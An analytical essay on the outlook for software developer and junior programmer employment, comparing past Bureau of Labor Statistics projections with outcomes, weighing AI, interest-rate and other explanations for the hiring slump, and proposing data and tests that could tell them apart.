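Over two years, the bureau cut its projected growth for developers by more than two fifths. It now expects about 100,000 fewer developers in 2035 than it had previously expected for 2033. A weaker economy can't explain the latest cut, since projected growth for all occupations rose slightly. The cause is unclear because the bureau's profile mentions only reasons for growth, such as AI, robotics and computer security.

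Even so, developer employment should grow about three times as fast as employment in the average occupation. But growth is expected to slow sharply. Developer employment rose about 10 percent in the three years to May 2025, and the bureau now expects the next rise of that size to take ten years.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that employment of computer programmers would fall 9.6 percent between 2023 and 2033. A year later, it projected a decline of 6 percent by 2034, or about 7,200 jobs. The official count of employees in the occupation fell by about 17,600 between May 2024 and May 2025 alone. Some of those programmers may have new job titles, but the bureau's forecasting method seems to have missed a fast decline.

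### How earlier projections turned out

The next table compares older projections with the growth in full-time employees in the household survey. The projections come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Fastest growing jobs, 2000-2010* (2001), Sargent, the bureau's handbook entry *Computer Software Engineers and Computer Programmers*, and two pages that republish the bureau's figures (Microsoft's *Job Statistics* and one by Sieling).

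| Occupation | Period | Projected | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers | 2000–10 | +90% to +100% | +38% |
| Software developers | 2002–12 | +45% | +49% |
| Software developers | 2004–14 | +46% | +51% |
| Software developers | 2010–20 | +28% to +32% | +76% by 2019 |
| Computer programmers | 2002–12 | +15% | −23% |
| Computer programmers | 2008–18 | −3% | −9% |
| Computer programmers | 2010–20 | +12% | −10% |

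These comparisons are rough because the projections also cover part-time and self-employed workers, and job titles changed over time. But the projection errors are large enough to be informative.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics made its least accurate forecast for developers at the top of the boom, when it expected their number to roughly double (first row). It also projected 68.6 percent growth for computer specialists overall (Bureau of Labor Statistics 2001), but computer and mathematical jobs grew by only about 5 percent. After the crash, the bureau nearly halved its ten-year projection of new IT jobs, from 2.15 million to 1.15 million, and the new projection was close for developers. This is some reason to take the recent cut seriously, though the projection made in 2010 was far too low.

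The Bureau of Labor Statistics has overestimated programmer employment every time. Even before the dot-com crash, its *Projected employment growth in information technology occupations, 1996-2006* forecast 697,000 programmers by 2006, when the household survey found 540,000 in full-time jobs. If this pattern continues, programmer employment will fall by more than the 6 percent the bureau projects by 2034.

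Across all occupations, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' record is only slightly better than chance. Its projections for 2014–24 correctly predicted whether employment would grow or decline in 19 of 22 occupational groups (86 percent), according to its *Occupational Projections Evaluation*. But employment grew in 18 of the groups, so predicting growth for all of them would have been almost as accurate. The bureau also projected average growth of 6.5 percent, about half the actual 12.9 percent.

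Projections made during a slump can be especially poor. In the middle of a recession, the Bureau of Labor Statistics projected which occupations would grow faster than the economy from 2008 to 2018. It was right only 52 percent of the time, about as often as a coin toss would be.

### Why a temporary fall looks like a permanent one

A few years of data can't easily separate a slump that will end from one that will leave permanent damage. Suppose an index of software hiring falls from 100 to 60. Its later path is

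index after t years = 100 − P − T × (1 − s)^t

where P is the permanent loss, T is the temporary loss, and s is the share of the remaining temporary loss that disappears each year.

The whole 40-point loss could be temporary and shrink by a tenth each year. Or 20 points could be permanent, while the temporary part shrinks by a fifth each year.

| Years after the low | All temporary | Half permanent |
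|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| 1 | 64.0 | 64.0 |
| 2 | 67.6 | 67.2 |
| 3 | 70.8 | 69.8 |
| 5 | 76.4 | 73.4 |
| 10 | 86.1 | 77.9 |
| 20 | 95.1 | 79.8 |

For the first three years, the two paths stay within about a point of each other, and real hiring data often move more than that by chance. After ten years the difference is 8 points, but by then students and companies have long since made their decisions. Indeed's index is only 18 months past its low, so the rebound so far fits either path. Telling them apart will take more years of data, because daily readings are each nearly the same as the last and don't help much.

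Programmers' full-time employment, for example, rose three years in a row after 2003, from 492,000 to 540,000. An observer in 2006 could reasonably have thought that programmers were recovering like developers, but in 2007 their employment fell to 485,000, below its 2003 low.

One past recovery is also very little evidence. Laplace's rule of succession assumes no prior knowledge of how often such slumps end. After r recoveries in n slumps, it puts the chance of another recovery at (r + 1) / (n + 2), which is two thirds for one recovery in one slump. If you count the decline in programmer jobs as a second slump that never ended, the chance is a half. Even these estimates are optimistic, because they treat the present slump as the same kind of event. Developer jobs recovered after 2003 partly because of smartphones and cloud computing, and no tool at the time could write a working program from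 a description.

### When AI could do the whole job

Forecasts of when AI could do an engineer's entire job range from a few years to several decades. Much of the disagreement is about whether recent progress will continue and what counts as the whole job.

METR's measurements show how much the first question matters. The April 2026 model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person 17.4 hours, and 80 percent of the time on tasks that take 3.1 hours. Starting from those limits, the table shows roughly when AI would manage a task that takes a person a working year, or 2,000 hours, if progress continued at various speeds.

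| Time for the limit to double | Succeeds half the time | Succeeds 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 129 days, as since 2023 | 2028 | 2029 |
| 1 year | 2033 | 2035 |
| 2 years | 2040 | 2045 |

I wouldn't treat any of these dates as a forecast. METR's tests become unreliable above 16 hours, so every date depends on extending a trend far beyond what anyone has measured. The exercise is useful because it shows that two people can accept the same test results and still disagree about the date by more than a decade.

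A year-long task may also be easier than a year of an engineer's job, because a test task comes with a clear goal, while engineers spend much of their time finding out what customers want and persuading colleagues to agree. Companies also take time to adopt tools that work. Staff at the Bureau of Labor Statistics think new technology usually displaces workers more slowly than technologists expect, and a 2022 article from the bureau found little sign in employment data since 1999 that automation was destroying jobs faster than before. But those data predate ChatGPT. If the first row of the table is even roughly right, AI could largely do the profession's work by itself six years before 2035, the end date of the official projection.

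## Evidence that would separate the explanations

All four explanations fit most of what has happened since 2022, partly because people came up with them to explain it. They differ more in their predictions. The table presents each explanation on its own, though many people believe a mixture.

| Observation | Interest rates and over-hiring | AI replaces juniors | Cheaper software | Too many graduates, jobs abroad |
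|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior hiring after a clear change in interest rates | Falls after increases, recovers after cuts | Stays low either way | Depends more on AI progress | Changes, but graduates still outnumber jobs |
| Junior share of software hires as the total rises | Returns to normal | Stays low or falls | Either | Normal, unless junior jobs move abroad |
| Hiring at firms that adopt coding agents | No effect | Fewer juniors | More engineers in total, perhaps after a few years | No effect |
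| Software output and engineering headcount | Both recover with investment | Output grows much faster | Both grow quickly | Output grows, American headcount lags |
| Pay of new and experienced engineers | Both recover | Gap widens | Both rise | Starting pay is weak until classes shrink |
| Graduates hired once classes are smaller | Follows the economy | Keeps falling | Rises until graduates run short | Holds steady, and fewer miss out |
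| Postings if AI investment falls | Recover if money gets cheaper | Junior postings stay low | Keep most of their gains | Little change |
| Countries that adopted AI at different speeds | Hiring follows local interest rates | Juniors lose most where adoption was fastest | Software hiring grows most where adoption was fastest | Hiring grows where engineers are cheap |

Some of the data already exist, but most of the useful results are at least a year away. The dates below are estimates.

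| Observation | Data source | Available | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior hiring and interest rates | Census employer records, LinkedIn | 2027 to 2029 | The Fed raises rates when the economy is strong |
| Junior share of hires | LinkedIn, Revelio | 2027 and 2028 | Experienced people taking junior jobs |
| Firms that adopt agents | AI companies' sales records, Revelio | About 2028 | Firms without one agent may use another |
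| Output and headcount | Official job counts, GitHub | About 2030 | Code is easier to count than useful software |
| Pay | ADP, Indeed | Now | Missing bonuses and company shares |
| Graduates hired | Census graduate earnings records | 2029 to 2031 | Graduates who give up on software |
| AI investment | Indeed | If investment falls | Interest rates would probably fall too |
| Countries | Indeed | Now | Different economies and employment laws |

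### Why interest rates are a poor test for now

The Fed raised its target rate to between 3.75 and 4 percent in September 2026, and the consultancy RSM expects another quarter-point increase on 9 December (*Market Minute*, 2026). Junior hiring should now weaken if interest rates control it.

The Federal Reserve raised rates because the economy was strong. Its *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026) describes improving hiring and a growing number of job openings. Junior hiring could therefore rise after the rate increase even if higher rates hurt it. Economists also need an unexpected change to isolate an effect, and investors expected this one. If venture funding takes one to three years to respond, much of the effect won't appear until late 2027 or later.

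If Indeed's index of software job postings returned to 100, its early-2020 level, while the Fed's rate was still near 4 percent, that would show that postings can recover without near-zero rates. A stall in postings would be harder to interpret, because openings at technology companies had already levelled off before the September increase.

A fall in AI investment would show how much of the rebound depends on it. More than 47 percent of software postings on Indeed mentioned AI in April 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Those postings account for roughly 34 of the index's 72 or so points, so losing them all would take the index far below its 2025 low. That is an extreme case, because many of the postings are for ordinary engineers who use AI tools.

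Such a fall could also affect interest rates, which heavy borrowing for AI infrastructure may be pushing up. Federal Reserve minutes from September note that lenders were demanding a large premium on the largest AI companies' debt. If the borrowing stopped, other software companies might be able to borrow more cheaply just as AI companies stopped hiring.

### Whether juniors come back when hiring does

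The best test is whether companies hire juniors again once they are hiring more engineers overall. After an ordinary hiring freeze, junior hiring should recover too, though a little later. But if AI does the work juniors used to do, companies can expand without them.

LinkedIn's hiring rates for December 2025, 0.93 for all software engineers and 0.78 for entry-level ones, provide a baseline. The second is 0.84 times the first, so entry-level hiring had fallen 16 percent behind engineering hiring as a whole since 2016.

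If the overall rate rises by about 30 percent, to 1.2, and stays there for two years, a ratio above 0.95 would be good evidence that the slump in junior hiring was cyclical. A ratio still below 0.85 would be good evidence that it was structural. These cutoffs are judgment calls, but choosing them in advance makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result.

The test works only if the overall rate rises. If it fell to 0.82 while the entry-level rate stayed at 0.78, the ratio would reach 0.95 without companies hiring more juniors. The two-year wait gives companies time to hire the experienced engineers who are still looking for work. Two years may be too short, since young workers in AI-exposed industries were still far behind more than two years after the 2001 recession. But waiting much longer creates another problem, because smaller computing classes will probably start graduating in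 2028 or 2029 and leave companies with fewer juniors to choose from.

Early evidence from job postings looks better for juniors than the usual headline suggests. Indeed Hiring Lab reports that senior roles made up 71 percent of the increase in software postings in the year to May 2026, but they also made up 69.3 percent of all software postings in the first quarter of 2026. If Indeed defined seniority the same way in both reports, senior and other postings grew at nearly the same rate. The other postings include mid-level jobs, though, so juniors may have gained less.

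Employment of the youngest developers will take longer to recover than hiring. In July 2025 it was about 20 percent below its late-2022 peak, so it would have to grow by 25 percent to return there. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab dashboard is the best source because it tracks developers by age every month. However, it includes only firms with five years of payroll records, and that five-year window moves forward each month, so from late 2027 it will no longer reach back to November 2022. Unless Stanford also keeps an older sample, the dashboard will lose its baseline before employment of young developers has had much time to recover.

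### Repeating the Copilot study for coding agents

The most convincing evidence that AI itself reduces junior hiring comes from comparing firms whose GitHub contract reviews happened to fall earlier or later. Raymond and Dillon point out that researchers could use the same method to study newer tools, because AI companies also sell upgrades and larger usage allowances through existing contracts with scheduled reviews.

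To study agents, researchers would need a list of review dates from before the agent went on sale. GitHub's later review dates might not work, since a firm's decision about Copilot could have changed them. The results would show what agents add at firms, most of which already have a coding assistant.

Competition between AI companies makes the study harder to repeat. Copilot had few rivals among large firms until mid-2025, so firms still waiting for a review mostly had no AI coding tool. Firms can now buy agents from several companies. Suppose agents cut junior hiring by 30 percent, and a review makes firms 20 percentage points more likely to buy one company's agent. If half of those extra buyers would otherwise have used a rival's agent, the review gives an agent to only 10 percent of firms that would not have had one, and average junior hiring falls by 3 percent. A study using only that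 company's sales records would divide 3 percent by 0.20 and estimate that agents cut junior hiring by 15 percent, half the true effect. Sales records from several AI companies would largely solve this problem.

The new study would also need more firms. In the Copilot study, the margin of error for all technical hiring was wide enough to include a small rise. If the margin shrinks as it usually does with a larger sample, ruling out zero change would take about 60 percent more firms. Following the firms for longer would also help. Raymond and Dillon calculate that if hiring stayed as low as in the first year, technical headcount at reviewed firms would be about 3.5 percent lower after two years, roughly the smallest difference their data could detect.

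Another large fall in junior hiring would show that the effect was not limited to an early tool or to managers' first reactions. If experienced hiring fell as well, senior engineers would have less reason to feel safe. A rise in total engineering hiring instead would be the best evidence yet for the Jevons argument within firms. Little or no effect on hiring would strengthen the case that interest rates and over-hiring explain the slump, provided the firms were really using the agents.

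### Comparing software output with the number of engineers

To find out whether cheaper software creates enough demand, researchers need to know how much more each engineer produces and how many more engineers companies employ. If prices fall in line with productivity, the earlier employment formula gives:

price elasticity = 1 + log(engineers compared with no AI) ÷ log(output per engineer compared with no AI)

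Nobody knows how many engineers there would have been without AI. Suppose that over three years AI raises output per engineer by 30 percent, while the number of engineers grows by 10 percent.

| Growth in engineers without AI | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.36 |
| 10% | 1.00 |
| 16% | 0.80 |

The same data imply that AI created jobs if employment would otherwise have stayed flat (first row), but eliminated jobs if employment would otherwise have kept growing at about 5 percent a year (third row).

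Output is hard to measure too. Raymond and Dillon could see how many people each firm employed, but not how much software work it did. Comparing juniors with seniors at the same firm avoids this problem, because both groups share the firm's total workload. Their study is therefore good evidence about who loses work, but not about whether demand for software has grown. To measure that, researchers would need to count finished programs that people use, since agents can produce any amount of code.

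A return to 5 percent annual growth in developer jobs, roughly the pace before 2022, would be strong evidence for the optimists if output per engineer was also rising quickly. It would be weaker evidence if an ordinary investment boom explained it. Growth of about 2 percent would suggest that demand for software was not keeping up with output per engineer, though the old pace may have been too fast to last anyway.

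The official count will respond slowly because it pools three years of surveys. The real method is more elaborate, but if the count were a simple average and actual growth jumped from 2 to 5 percent in May 2026, the count would grow by 2.75 percent in the year to May 2027, 3.75 percent the next year and 4.75 percent the year after.

### Pay, smaller classes and other countries

Iscenko and Curto Millet recommend tracking pay as well as employment. Comparing the two is particularly useful for testing whether there are too many graduates, since a glut should lower starting pay but not hiring, while weaker demand should lower both. Once graduating classes shrink, starting pay should rise if a glut was the main problem. If AI has replaced junior work, the number of graduates hired should keep falling even with fewer applicants.

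Pay needs adjusting for inflation, because companies reluctant to cut starting salaries can let them fall behind prices instead. In June 2026 advertised pay for all American jobs was growing by 2.4 percent a year while prices rose 3.5 percent, according to Indeed Hiring Lab. Indeed's published figure for software pay doesn't separate new from experienced engineers, so it can't show whether the pay gap between them is growing.

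Data from other countries can partly test explanations of the American job market. Between January 2025 and the summer of 2026, British software postings rose 14 percent while all British postings fell about 10 percent, according to Fortune (2026). Much of the increase was in senior and AI jobs, as in the United States. American tax and visa changes can't easily explain the British increase, but faster adoption of AI might. Software's share of postings has not risen in Germany or France, which would fit slower adoption there. A proper test would need AI adoption rates for many countries and a comparison of junior and senior hiring in each, since a weak national economy hurts both.

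A large shift of work abroad would show up in Indian data. Total Indian job postings on Indeed rose 8.3 percent in the year to July 2026, but hiring in technology occupations weakened, according to IANS's *India's job postings rebound in July, ending three-month slide* (2026). Postings for IT infrastructure, operations and support fell 24 percent. This is evidence that technology work has not generally moved to India, though foreign companies' own offices there could still be hiring software engineers.

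### How far one result should change your mind

Suppose you think there is a 60 percent chance that the slump in junior hiring is mainly cyclical and a 40 percent chance that it is mainly structural. Now suppose engineering hiring recovers for two years, but the junior ratio stays below 0.85.

To update, you need to judge how likely that result was under each explanation. Say it had a 60 percent chance if the cause was structural and a 20 percent chance if it was cyclical, since juniors might simply have been slow to recover. The likelihood ratio is 60 ÷ 20 = 3, and the rule is:

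new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

This evidence triples the odds of a structural cause, from 2:3 to 2:1, which raises the probability from 40 to 67 percent. Someone who started at 10 percent should move to 25 percent, so two people can accept the same evidence and still disagree.

If the ratio did not stay below 0.85, the probability of a structural cause falls from 40 to 25 percent. That outcome had a 40 percent chance under a structural cause and an 80 percent chance under a cyclical one, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.5.

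All these numbers are illustrative. A common mistake is to count the same evidence twice. Low junior hiring causes low junior employment, so if employment of 22-to-25-year-olds also stayed low, that would add very little evidence. Multiplying by 3 again would wrongly raise your probability to 86 percent.

### What no test can settle soon

Interest rates and AI can act together, so there may be no correct way to divide the fall in hiring between them. Suppose high interest rates alone would cut junior hiring by 20 percent and AI alone by 10 percent, but together they cut it by 45 percent because companies under pressure to save money try harder to use AI. Removing AI would restore 25 percentage points of hiring, and removing high interest rates would restore 35. These add up to more than the total fall because each includes the effect of the two acting together, so one researcher could correctly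 say that AI explains most of the fall and another that interest rates do.

AI also changes faster than researchers can study it. The best study of Copilot's effect on hiring came out almost four years after large companies could first buy the tool. By then, agents could do tasks that took a skilled person days. A study of today's agents may be just as outdated when it comes out.

Broad employment data may stay inconclusive for years. Meng and Chen calculate that the margin of error in their comparison of 686 occupations would have to shrink by 51 to 64 percent to rule out the possibility that employers turned all the time saved by AI into job cuts. Halving a margin of error usually takes about four times as much data, and there are few more occupations to add. Heavier use of AI would probably help more, because it would make any effect larger. Meng and Chen also estimate how small an effect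 researchers could detect with future data, but say this estimate does not predict when the question will be resolved.

Even a clear result in 2028 would not prove that the loss of junior jobs was permanent. Companies could find new work for beginners in 2032, or AI could take over senior work and make the distinction irrelevant.

### Data that would help

The most important missing statistic is a count of hires by both age and occupation. The Census Bureau's Quarterly Workforce Indicators give hires only by age and industry. Economic Innovation Group (2026) recommends adding occupation. States could collect it when employers file unemployment insurance taxes. The Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Employer Reports in Understanding Labor Markets* also mentions this option. Payroll and career-data companies could publish such counts sooner. ADP, for example, already has workers'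 ages, occupations and start dates, so it could report the number of developers aged 22 to 25 hired each month.

Researchers also need to know which firms use AI, and how much. A Census Bureau survey asks businesses about AI every two weeks. But federal surveys often ask only yes-or-no questions about it and don't connect the answers to what happens to the firms' workers, according to *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (Beech, 2026). A firm where one manager uses a chatbot can look the same in this data as one where agents write most of the code. AI companies have much better records. The Foundation for American Innovation proposes agreements under which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic would share anonymised usage data, and ADP, LinkedIn, Revelio and Indeed would share data on jobs.

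The Foundation for American Innovation also proposes that the monthly household survey ask workers whether they use generative AI for work, how often, and whether their employer provided it. This would supply some of the information on AI use by occupation that Meng and Chen lacked. It would reveal little about young developers, because the survey covers roughly 60,000 households but reaches only a few dozen young developers a month.

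A bill described by Senator Kelly's office (2026) would update the official survey of job openings, hires and layoffs to help track technological change, and would add AI questions to a Census business survey. In a letter, Senator Young's office asks the statistical agencies to make fuller use of their existing surveys. Neither proposal would show how many junior programmers are hired unless the agencies also recorded age and occupation.
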